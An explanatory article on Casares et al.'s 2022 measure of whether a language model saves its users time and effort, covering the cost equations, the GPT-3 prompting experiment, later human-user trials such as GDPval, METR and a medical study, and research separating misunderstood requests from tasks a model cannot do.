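# Casares et al.'s measure of how useful, general and safe a language model is for the people who prompt it

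## What the measure compares: a person alone and a person with a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It can translate, do sums or write songs if a person phrases the request so that the most likely continuation is the answer. In their 2022 AAAI conference paper, *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues proposed judging such a program by what ordinary people get out of it with requests they write themselves.

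Casares et al.'s measure compares two costs of a task. The unassisted cost combines the time a person takes to do the task alone with any flaws in the result. The assisted cost covers the same two things when the person gives the task to a model, and the time then includes thinking up the request, reading the output and checking it. The model is worth using when the assisted cost is lower.

The lead author, Pablo Moreno Casares, worked at the Complutense University of Madrid. Bao Sheng Loe, John Burden, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo were at Cambridge, and Hernández-Orallo was also at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They tried the measure on GPT-3, a since superseded model that OpenAI presented in 2020, and asked whether it failed because it misread requests or because it was unable to carry them out.

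### Prompts, and the complaint about reported successes

A prompt is the text that a person gives a language model to continue. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) uses translation as an example. Any good predictor given the words "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:" will continue with a valid Italian translation, because that is the most plausible continuation. By the same logic, one model could do any task for which someone can find the right prompt, though not necessarily well. GPT-3 was an early proof of concept, because people could use it on new tasks without retraining it, either by just asking (a zero-shot prompt) or by including a few solved examples in the prompt (a few-shot prompt).

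GPT-3's output depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. Moreno Casares and colleagues show it continuing a text that begins "A song for a two-year-old child" and ends "goes like this:". GPT-3 produced a verse about a bird in a cage. When the prompt instead told the reader to write a song for a two-year-old about a skateboarding cat and a dog with a ball, GPT-3 continued with "This is your chance to be creative!", which is a plausible next sentence but not a song.

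Researchers at the time were reporting striking results from language models on tasks the models hadn't been trained for. Moreno Casares and colleagues object that these reports usually rest on hand-picked tasks and the best prompts available. They also object to lenient scoring, in which an evaluator credits the correct part of an output and ignores the nonsense after it. These methods are reasonable for learning what a model can do at its best, but someone typing a request at home has none of these advantages, and small changes to a prompt could make the results much worse.

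Casares et al. instead want to measure the average case, under conditions like those of real use. They see direct prompting as the closest thing yet to a general-purpose AI system because anyone can ask for anything, whereas the digital assistants of the time took plain-language orders only for a fixed set of tasks. Tuning a prompt to one narrow task loses that openness. They also argue against scoring the model by itself, because that would assume a system "magically guessing what the user wants", when explaining what one wants is part of the work.

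### Wrappers and unwrappers

A prompter, the person who writes instructions for a language model, has to turn a task into a prompt and the model's output into an answer. Moreno Casares and colleagues call the method for making the prompt a wrapper, *w*, and the method for extracting the answer an unwrapper, *u*.

Casares et al. use addition as their example. One wrapper turns the instance 13 + 2 into the prompt "The sum of 13 and 2 is:" and 7 + 12 into "The sum of 7 and 12 is:". Another prompter might prefer "How much is thirteen plus two?", which takes a little more work because it means turning digits into words.

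If the model returns "15", the user can use the answer as it is. If it returns "the same as the sum of 2 and 13, which is 15", the answer is correct, but a reader has to find it in the sentence, and a script that collects answers automatically would have trouble extracting it. The output "15, and the sum of 13 and 2 is 17" is worse. A lenient evaluator reads only up to the comma and records a success, but a user has two answers and must decide which to believe.

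### The two costs in symbols

Write *x* for one instance of a task, p(x) for the probability of meeting that instance, and *y* for an answer. The unassisted cost of *n* instances, equation (2) in the paper, is

C_H(n) = n · Σ p(x) · p_H(y|x) · ( L(x, y) + β · G_H(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all instances and answers. The term p_H(y|x) is the probability that the person, H, answers *x* with *y*. L is the loss, from 0 for a fully useful answer to 1 for a useless one. G_H is the effort of producing the answer, which the authors measured in seconds. Since seconds and loss are different units, the weight β sets how much loss a second of effort is worth. The cost of one instance is therefore the expected loss plus the weighted effort, and *n* instances cost *n* times as much, because the authors assume that people do not speed up with practice.

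The assisted cost, equation (3), has more parts:

C_H,M(n) = Σ p_H(w, u) · { α · D_H(w, u) + n · Σ p(x) · p_M(y|w(x)) · ( L(x, u(y)) + T ) }

T = γ · ( W_H(w, x) + U_H(u, y) ) + δ · V_H(x, u(y))

The prompt is w(x), the instance in its wrapper. The model, M, returns the output *y* with probability p_M(y|w(x)), since the same prompt can produce different outputs. The prompter extracts the answer u(y), and L is the loss of that answer, on the same scale as before.

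T covers the effort of handling a single instance. W_H is the effort of fitting the instance into the wrapper, U_H is the effort of finding the answer in the output, and V_H is the effort of validating the answer, or checking that it makes sense and is useful. Validating usually takes much less effort than solving. If the model completes "The sum of 13 and 2 is" with "a number", a person can reject the answer at a glance.

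D_H is the effort of devising the wrapper and unwrapper. It is not multiplied by *n*, so the prompter makes this effort only once, however many instances follow. The weight α applies to devising, γ to wrapping and unwrapping, and δ to validation, just as β applies to solving. Someone who finds checking more tiresome than typing can give δ a higher value than γ. If all the weights are equal, effort is just total time.

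The outer sum accounts for how different people prompt the model. The term p_H(w, u) is the probability that a person uses a given wrapper and unwrapper. A benchmark with one tuned prompt in effect sets this probability to 1 for that prompt and to 0 for every other. Moreno Casares and colleagues average over the prompts that people actually write, including clumsy ones. In their experiment, they estimated this average by counting each collected prompt once.

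Casares et al. call C_H,M − C_H the "expected gain", but both quantities are costs, so the difference is negative when the model helps. A positive "gain" means that the person would have done better alone.

### A worked example

In this invented example, every effort weight is 0.005 per second, so 200 seconds of work count as much as one useless answer. Working alone, a person spends 60 seconds on each instance and produces answers with a loss of 0.3. The loss plus the weighted effort is 0.3 + 60 × 0.005 = 0.6 per instance.

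With the model, the person first spends 120 seconds devising a wrapper and an unwrapper, which counts as 0.6. Each instance then takes 20 seconds to wrap, 10 to unwrap and 10 to validate, which together count as 0.2. The answers have a loss of 0.2, so each instance adds 0.4 to the initial 0.6.

A single instance costs 1.0 with the model and 0.6 without it. Three instances cost 1.8 either way, and each instance after that costs 0.2 less with the model. Ten instances cost 4.6 with the model and 6.0 without it, an "expected gain" of −1.4.

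Now suppose that half the prompters write wrappers that lead to a loss of 0.8, with the same effort as everyone else. For them, loss plus effort comes to 1.0 per instance, which raises the average over all prompters from 0.4 to 0.7. The figure for working alone is 0.6, so on average using the model is worse than working alone, no matter how many instances there are. The other half still break even at three instances. The model would therefore look useful on a benchmark that used only their wrapper, even though it is harmful on average across all prompters.

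The average is quite sensitive to the share of prompters who write the poor wrappers. If only a quarter do, the average assisted cost is 0.55 per instance and the model breaks even at twelve instances. Once the share reaches a third, the model no longer saves anything per instance.

### What the equations leave to the user, and what they lack

The equations don't set the weights, and changing them can reverse the conclusion about whether the model helps. If the population stays half-and-half but every effort weight rises to 0.02 per second, as it might for a person with very little time, an instance done alone costs 1.5. With the model, the average cost is 1.3 per instance, plus a one-time 2.4 for devising the wrapper. The model now breaks even at twelve instances, where before it never did, although neither the model nor the prompters have changed. Any single figure for the gain should therefore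 be reported with its weights. The weights are irrelevant only when time and quality both favour the same option, as they mostly did for GPT-3. On three of the four tasks in the experiment, people spent longer with the model and got no better answers.

The equations have no term for the time or money it takes to run the model. They also describe a single prompt and a single output, which matters most for validation, because the prompter spends time on a check that cannot change the result. In the example, the unlucky half spend ten seconds inspecting a poor answer and then take its full loss of 0.8. Real people would throw the answer away. If they did the task by hand instead, they would lose 0.2 per instance to the wasted handling and 0.6 to the work, a total of 0.8 rather than 1.0. The average loss over all prompters would drop from 0.7 to 0.6 per instance, the same as working alone, and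 the only net loss would be the time spent devising wrappers. After a few failures these people would presumably stop using the model for that task, and equation (3) doesn't allow for that choice either.

Longer interactions fit even less well, and they have become more common. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users now send three times as many requests as they did seven months earlier to large reasoning models, which are typically used for harder problems over longer periods. When a model works through many steps, a person may answer its questions or correct its course. In equation (3), the output depends on one initial prompt, but in a long session it also depends on what the person types after seeing the first results. Treating the whole session as a single output and adding up all the person's interventions as wrapping effort would not remove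 this mismatch.

### Charging a failure as the time to redo the work

A later accounting from OpenAI deals with the discarded answer directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, presented a benchmark of 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. Other experts compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's without knowing which was which, and the share of comparisons that the model won is its win rate. On a subset of 220 tasks the researchers then estimated how long an expert would need who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it falls short:

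expected time = M_T + R_T + (1 − win rate) · H_T

M_T is the model's running time, R_T is the expert's review time and H_T is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. A matching formula uses money instead of time. On average, H_T was 404 minutes and R_T was 109 minutes. The researchers also derived a version in which the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts and does the task only if they all fail. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the expected time approaches (M_T + R_T) divided by the win rate.

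Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these speeds relative to an unaided expert:

| Model | Win rate | Running time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries, then redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 was ninety times as fast as the expert if we count only its running time. With review and rework included, its advantage shrank to 12 percent, and GPT-4o slowed its user down. These results illustrate the argument of Moreno Casares and colleagues with newer models and professional work. They left out the cost of running the model, but this made little difference, at least in this case, because one GPT-5 attempt cost under a dollar, by the published ratio, compared with $361 of expert time.

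Under the formula, trying the model once saves time only if the win rate exceeds the running and review time divided by the time the expert needs to do the whole task alone. On these averages, that break-even point is about 28 percent. The best models have since far exceeded it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a rate of 84.9 percent on GDPval, with ties included. If ties count as successes and review still takes 109 minutes, the expected time is about 170 minutes plus the model's running time, less than half the 404 minutes the expert takes alone. Review accounts for most of that time, and unless it became quicker, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast.

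Counting a failure as rework is clearer than using a graded loss, because it needs no weight to convert loss into seconds, but it is also cruder. When experts looked again at the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", yet the formula adds the full time of the task for each one. It adds no more for the roughly 3 percent of failures that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula omits the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. They also leave out the possibility that the human's own work is unsatisfactory, which equation (2) covers through the loss of the unassisted answer.

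The largest difference concerns the prompter. The GDPval formula has no counterpart to D_H, W_H or p_H(w, u), because each task comes with one complete and precise request from an expert. The researchers ran one test with prompts averaging 42 percent of the original length, which omitted where to find certain data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The speeds in the table therefore apply to an expert who already has a full written brief and spends no time writing it.

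## The GPT-3 experiment and later trials with human users

The GDPval formula leaves out the work of writing the request. Moreno Casares and colleagues timed that work in their 2022 experiment. Volunteers wrote prompts for four everyday tasks and saw GPT-3's answers. The researchers then compared the time and the results with those of other volunteers who did the same tasks by hand.

### Four tasks, three questionnaires

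To represent a wide range of tasks with only a few, the researchers chose one task for each of four broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchy of human mental abilities. They wrote three instances of each task.

| Ability | Task | What makes an instance harder |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Work out a price after discounts | More operations |
| Communication | Write an email telling a customer how an investment turned out | Worse news |
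| Reasoning | Propose a recipe from listed ingredients and utensils | More ingredients and utensils |
| Creative writing | Write a song for a two-year-old about animals and what they are doing | More animals |

The order of the emails relies on people's reluctance to deliver bad news, which should make them take more time over the wording.

The researchers recruited the volunteers through posts on social networks and internet forums and split them at random into two groups. The 36 people in the prompting group filled in two questionnaires. The first explained with examples what an autocompletion system does and asked for a prompt for each of the twelve instances, which produced 432 prompts. The researchers gave these to a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, with default settings and a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer. In the second questionnaire, each person received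 the answers to their own prompts, extracted the relevant part of each and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The other 34 people did the twelve instances unaided and rated their own answers on the same scale.

The researchers treated the time spent on the first prompt for a task as devising plus wrapping, and the time spent on each of the other two as wrapping alone, so they estimated devising time (D_H) from the difference. They timed unwrapping (U_H) and unaided work (G_H) directly, and measured validation (V_H) as the time a person took to choose a rating. They converted each rating *s* to a loss using L = 1 − (s − 1)/4, so a 5 gives 0, a 3 gives 0.5 and a 1 gives 1. They used means for ratings but medians for times, because some participants got distracted halfway through a form despite instructions not to stop.

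### Slower on three tasks, level on one

| Task | Time with GPT-3, compared with working alone | Mean loss with GPT-3 | Mean loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Longer (p < 0.000001) | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Email | Longer (p = 0.01) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Recipe | Longer (p < 0.000001) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Song | No evidence of a difference (p = 0.33) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. A loss of 0.61 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5, and a loss of 0.31 to about 3.8. On discounts, people took longer with GPT-3 and got answers they found much less useful, and the email results were nearly as bad.

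On songs, GPT-3 and the volunteers came out level on both counts. Moreno Casares and colleagues think this is because a song is easy to describe and judge but hard to write, and delegating should help most with tasks like that. Even so, GPT-3 only matched volunteers who rated their own lyrics about 3.1 out of 5.

The paper is inconsistent about recipes. The researchers write that GPT-3 had a higher loss on the first three tasks, including recipes, but their table lists a loss of 0.35 for both groups, and a few lines earlier they call the recipe losses similar. The table is the better guide, and it implies that recipes took people longer with GPT-3 but the results were equally useful. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), a team that included much of the original group, later used the experiment this way in *Your Prompt is My Command*. They cite it as evidence that the time and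 effort of interacting with a model can outweigh the benefits even when its outputs are about as good as the user's own. The two groups were also rating rather different things, since people just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote out the whole recipe but called for ingredients that were not available.

The volunteers found the email the hardest task to write a prompt for. They took much longer to devise a prompt for it than for the other tasks, and 33 percent of the email prompts lacked information that the model needed, compared with at most 14 percent for any other task. No model can include the amount the customer lost if the prompt doesn't mention it. Some of the loss on this task therefore probably comes from how people wrote their prompts.

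### How far to trust these results

With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could detect the large gap on discounts but might easily have missed a modest one, so the ties on recipes and songs do not prove equality. The average also depends on who the prompters are. Good English and earlier experience with language models seemed to help, and volunteers from internet forums are not representative of the public.

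The ratings are a weaker measure than the times. One group rated a machine's output and the other rated its own work, which people tend to overrate. Participants also judged usefulness rather than correctness. The researchers suspect that some answers scored badly because the questions, such as the price of a two-for-one offer, were too trivial for help to seem useful. A member of the team therefore also scored GPT-3's answers, and the paper's analysis of difficulty uses those scores.

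At least one inference from the self-ratings looks wrong. Moreno Casares and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between previous use of language models and self-assessed loss, and suggested that inexperienced people may be easier to impress. But a lower loss is a better rating, so the correlation as described would mean that experienced users were more impressed.

The time comparison somewhat disadvantages the model. It adds all the time spent devising a prompt to a single instance, though the prompt only has to be devised once. It also counts the seconds spent choosing a rating as validation for the prompting group, while the unaided group's time covers only producing the answer. The prompters also couldn't reword the request and try again after a bad answer, as people normally would. However, participants lost nothing by accepting a poor answer. The researchers concede that this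 matters most for the email, because bad news for a real customer is hard to imitate in a form.

The body of the paper reports time and loss separately and doesn't choose the weights needed to combine them into the two costs. GPT-3 comes out worse on discounts, emails and recipes under any positive weights, but there is no figure for how much worse. The medians also can't go straight into the equations, which require expected values. A few very slow prompters can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median.

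### The published prompts

Moreno Casares and colleagues publicly released the prompts, GPT-3's answers, the times and the ratings in encrypted files, to keep the prompts out of the training data of later models. The key is in the accompanying instructions, so any researcher can read the files. They wanted others to be able to give the same prompts to a new model and only have to evaluate its answers, since the slow human work was already done.

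Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. The authors last updated the files in July 2022. A rerun would be cheap, but it would answer a narrower question than the original experiment. New raters would have to stand in for the people who wrote the prompts, and reading and checking times would have to be measured again. The form also described the system to the volunteers as autocompletion, and people now write to chatbots differently. A chatbot can also ask for the missing details of an email before writing it.

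### Short tasks with a stronger model

New trials with human users are therefore the better evidence, but they take so long to run and publish that even recent ones tested models well behind those of late 2026.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, came closest to repeating the 2022 comparison. They randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four short tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The tasks came from a set of 24, with an easy and a difficult version of each of twelve types, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. The researchers discarded wrong and poor answers before comparing times, which removed about 5 percent of the answers from people working alone and 2 percent of those from people using the model. This held quality roughly constant, so the comparison is mostly about time.

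People took an average of 86.2 seconds per task with GPT-4o and 93.7 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the easy versions, they took longer with the model, 70.2 seconds rather than 60.2. If the averages weighted easy and difficult versions equally, the model saved about 25 seconds on the difficult ones. Even those took people less than five minutes without help, so GPT-4o probably began to save time at a fairly low level of difficulty.

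People spent 48.7 seconds on prompting, even though they copied 41 percent of their prompts straight from the instructions, and 37.6 seconds on processing the response. Together, these steps took up most of the time the model might have saved. People reported less mental effort with the model than without it, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale. Measuring effort in seconds, as the 2022 experiment did, would miss this benefit.

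Moreno Casares and colleagues expected assistance to become more worthwhile as users adapted to the models. Yu and colleagues found little sign of this within a single session. A separate sample of 600 people predicted that the model would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with the model chose it for 44.5 percent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 percent for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used the model were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Months of practice might have a different effect, but this design could not detect it.

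### Good answers that users did not get

The gap between a model and its users is especially clear with medical questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues reported a trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked which conditions might explain them and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

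When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right next step, which was about 43 percent of the time overall.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with users, depending on the model, so part of the drop came before users chose an answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that users added symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the drop came when users chose their answer. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct,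 and users were hardly better than the models at picking the correct ones. In the 2022 paper's terms, users lost quality both in wrapping the task and in unwrapping the answer.

The wording of users' messages also affected the model's advice. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

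Having a second model play the patient would be a cheaper way to test many wordings. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but a higher score on complete descriptions would not be evidence of that.

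### Professional tasks on which assistance helped

Language models clearly helped people in a larger experiment on office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly assigned each to one of thirteen models or to a control group without one. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing a statistical test. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it received a grade of five or more.

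This design avoids several weaknesses of the 2022 experiment, since the participants had money at stake and did not grade themselves. The pay scheme also makes up for the missing weights by setting a price on both time and quality. With a model, base earnings, which reflect speed alone, rose from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, and the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91. Earnings including the bonus rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. The exchange rate between time and quality is explicit but crude, because raising a grade from two to four earned nothing extra, while raising it from four to five doubled the pay.

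The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Participants had only a text chat with limited tools, so this result is a poor guide to current systems that can operate the software themselves.

Merali also found that newer models made people faster but did not improve the quality of their work. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent. On the analysis and writing tasks, the strongest models alone earned grades above 6, but people who used them got about 4.3, the same as people who used much weaker models. Unaided people got 3.52. Users improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

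A smaller trial also found time savings. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave design tasks to 50 designers and 50 product managers, some of whom had a tool that builds prototypes from prompts. Those with the tool finished about 20 percent sooner, and the product managers gained more than the designers. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, and the 20 percent figure covers only participants who completed the tasks.

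### Developers who no longer want to work alone

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. At first, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

METR (2026) reported on a second round, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by an estimated 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown for the newcomers.

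The true savings were probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Time was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

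The 2022 experiment did not have this selection problem, because the researchers set the tasks and few people depended on a language model at the time. METR is considering a return to fixed tasks, along with shorter experiments and higher pay.

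## Safety: telling a misunderstood request from a task the model cannot do

When people get poor answers from a model in a trial, the results may not show whether the model was unable to do the task or did a different task from the one they had in mind. Moreno Casares and colleagues consider doing the wrong task more dangerous in most cases, and they used the difficulty of their tasks to look for this failure in GPT-3.

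### Intent, understanding and competence

In AI safety, alignment means roughly that a system does what people want it to do. An older account splits it in two: the system must try to do what the person wants (intent) and must be able to do it (competence). Moreno Casares and colleagues add a third part:

alignment = intent + understanding + competence

The plus signs join requirements that must all be met, so extra competence can't make up for missing understanding. Casares et al. use "understanding" to mean command understanding, which is grasping a request well enough to attempt the right task. A dog that fetches slippers on command has it, although it can't parse the sentence. They exclude cases like King Midas, who regretted getting exactly what he asked for, because they don't want to assume a system that second-guesses its users.

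Casares et al. argue that a very capable system that does task A when someone asked for task B may do more damage than a system that can do neither. They give the example of a model that answers a question about the ingredients of a "brownie bomb" as if it were about a real bomb. To cause this harm, a model must both misread the request and be competent enough to carry out the wrong task, so making it more capable without improving its understanding could make such accidents worse.

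The argument relies on examples because none of the four tasks in the GPT-3 experiment could do much harm. It also depends on people noticing mistakes. Wrong medical advice that looks right can injure someone even if the model understood the question.

### Reading loss against difficulty

GPT-3 could not reliably explain its own answers, so Casares et al. proposed an indirect way to tell misunderstanding from inability. A researcher plots the model's loss on instances of one task against their difficulty (ħ). If loss is low on the easy instances and rises on the harder ones, the model must have understood the request to do the easy ones correctly, so the rise points to limited competence. If loss is already high on the easiest instances, the model may have misunderstood the request, may have no competence at the task, or both.

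The rise is clear evidence of limited competence only if harder instances are no harder to understand. That condition is doubtful for discount problems, because those with more operations also take more words to describe.

Casares et al. applied this diagnosis to a team member's scores of GPT-3's answers, with three levels of difficulty per task. On the discount problems, loss rose with difficulty, but even the easiest problem had a mean loss of 0.71, which they read as an understanding gap. The other three tasks showed no clear trend. Casares et al. suggest that GPT-3 partly understood the recipe requests, and that the songs and especially the emails were too hard at every level to tell misunderstanding from inability.

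### Why 0.71 fits either cause

Under Casares et al.'s own rule, a high loss on the easiest instance can mean either that the model misunderstood the request or that it cannot do the task. A model that understands every prompt but calculates badly could have an average loss of 0.71 on that instance. A model that calculates perfectly but, for 71 percent of prompts, continues the text instead of answering would have the same average loss.

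Some of the loss may also come from the prompters. At most 14 percent of the discount prompts lacked necessary information. If 14 percent of the prompts for the easiest problem did, and each led to a useless answer, they would account for 0.14 of the loss and leave 0.57 unexplained.

An even easier problem, such as half of ten pounds, would help. If GPT-3 solved it, the original "easiest" problem was not easy enough. Casares et al. acknowledge that they had trouble finding a good range because GPT-3 could do so little.

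Another check is to reword the same problem. If some wordings reliably produce the right answer, the model can do the calculation, and its failures on other wordings have some other cause. It is more likely that the model can't do the calculation if every wording fails. The 2022 data provide a rough version of this check because 36 people wrote their own prompts for the same discount. The mean of 0.71 doesn't show whether certain wordings worked, but the published answers might.

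### Rewording the question and asking the model what it read

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on later models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, chameleons of three colours change colour when they meet, and the solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't in the original, but the easy version starts with equal numbers of two colours, so those chameleons can pair off and all turn the third colour.

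Models did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3 percent correct to 19.6, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2. A plot of loss against difficulty would slope downward, which the 2022 diagnosis does not explain. In 22 of 97 cases, o1, an earlier reasoning model, gave a wrong answer that was almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. All nine models tested improved. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55 to 66, and o3 from 75 to 80. So at least part of the failure came from the puzzles' resemblance to a famous one, not from an inability to do the reasoning. The errors that remained after rewording could have either cause.

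*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models understood a question separately from whether they answered it successfully. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, were given factual questions. Each model answered the question in one call and, in another, chose which task the question set: the intended one, a similar one, or neither. If the question asked for a name, the similar task might ask for a category.

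The models misread the request and chose the wrong task in 1.7 to 10.7 percent of cases, depending on the model. In 56.4 percent of cases, they identified the task correctly but still got the answer wrong. On these figures, misreading accompanied only about one failure in twenty. Looking only at wrong answers would also miss 32 percent of the misread questions, because the models' answers to them still passed the check. When the researchers rewrote questions to reduce misreading, mostly by adding a line that stated what the answer should be, misreading fell from 4.16 to 2.31 percent, but the failure rate fell by only one percentage point.

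This is fairly strong evidence against inferring misunderstanding from high loss, at least for short factual questions. Everyday requests are easier to misread. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues had college students report on their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. The students said that 45 of 194 conversations failed, and the researchers attributed 15 of those failures to misinterpretation, more than to any other cause. The students chose which conversations to report, so the proportion may be different in ordinary use.

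### Errors on easy questions, and whether people notice them

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, again including Hernández-Orallo, ran a much larger test of how errors vary with difficulty. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, along with practical tasks such as reformatting data. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. To place the questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, they surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed. They classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, where avoidant meant that the model declined or produced something that was not an answer.

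Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, but the models still got some easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording, but it still affected them at every level of difficulty. The tuned models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible.

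In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Outside these cases, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which people mistook wrong answers for correct ones rarely enough for safe use. Mistakes that look competent can therefore be dangerous whether or not the model understood the question, which weakens the case for the 2022 ranking of the two failures.

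The newest models in that study date from 2023, and none used external tools or long chains of reasoning. Later models make far fewer errors on easy questions. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on Dutch word puzzles. On puzzles solved in all three human attempts, GPT-4o scored 78.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 95.3 percent. On puzzles that people got wrong every time, the scores were 31.8 and 72.5 percent. The newer model still did better on the puzzles that people found easy, but it missed nearly one in twenty of them.

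As models improve, human difficulty may also become a worse way to order the instances. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the questions people find hard and the questions a model gets wrong diverge as the model reasons for longer. A loss curve for such a model could look irregular because the instances are ordered by how hard they are for people, not for the model.

Models also remain sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing a set of mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 89.7 percent, slightly more than the much older GPT-3.5's.

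In a May 2025 survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Finding a particular mistake is harder than knowing that they occur. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and experts reviewed the assessments. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments.

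### Harm that the average leaves out

The cost formula has no separate term for safety. A harmful answer can affect the result only through the loss, which cannot exceed 1, the value for a useless answer. In an invented example, one model's answers have a loss of 0.20, except for one in a thousand that is dangerous and has a loss of 1, so its mean loss is 0.2008. A second model's answers all have a loss of 0.21, and none are dangerous. If both models require the same effort, the first has the lower cost. The second would have the lower cost only if a dangerous answer had a loss above about 10, which the scale does not allow.

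The loss also depends only on the task and the answer, but the same answer can be safe for one person and harmful to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues use the term User Welfare Safety for how safe advice is for the person who acts on it. In one of their examples, a user asks about getting in shape for a big event. Ordinary diet advice suits a healthy runner but could harm a teenager who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The model may understand the question and answer it competently in both cases.

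The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed level or rose, so adding a profile did not always lower the rating.

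Adding up to five facts about the user to the question raised scores for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings made without a profile. Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

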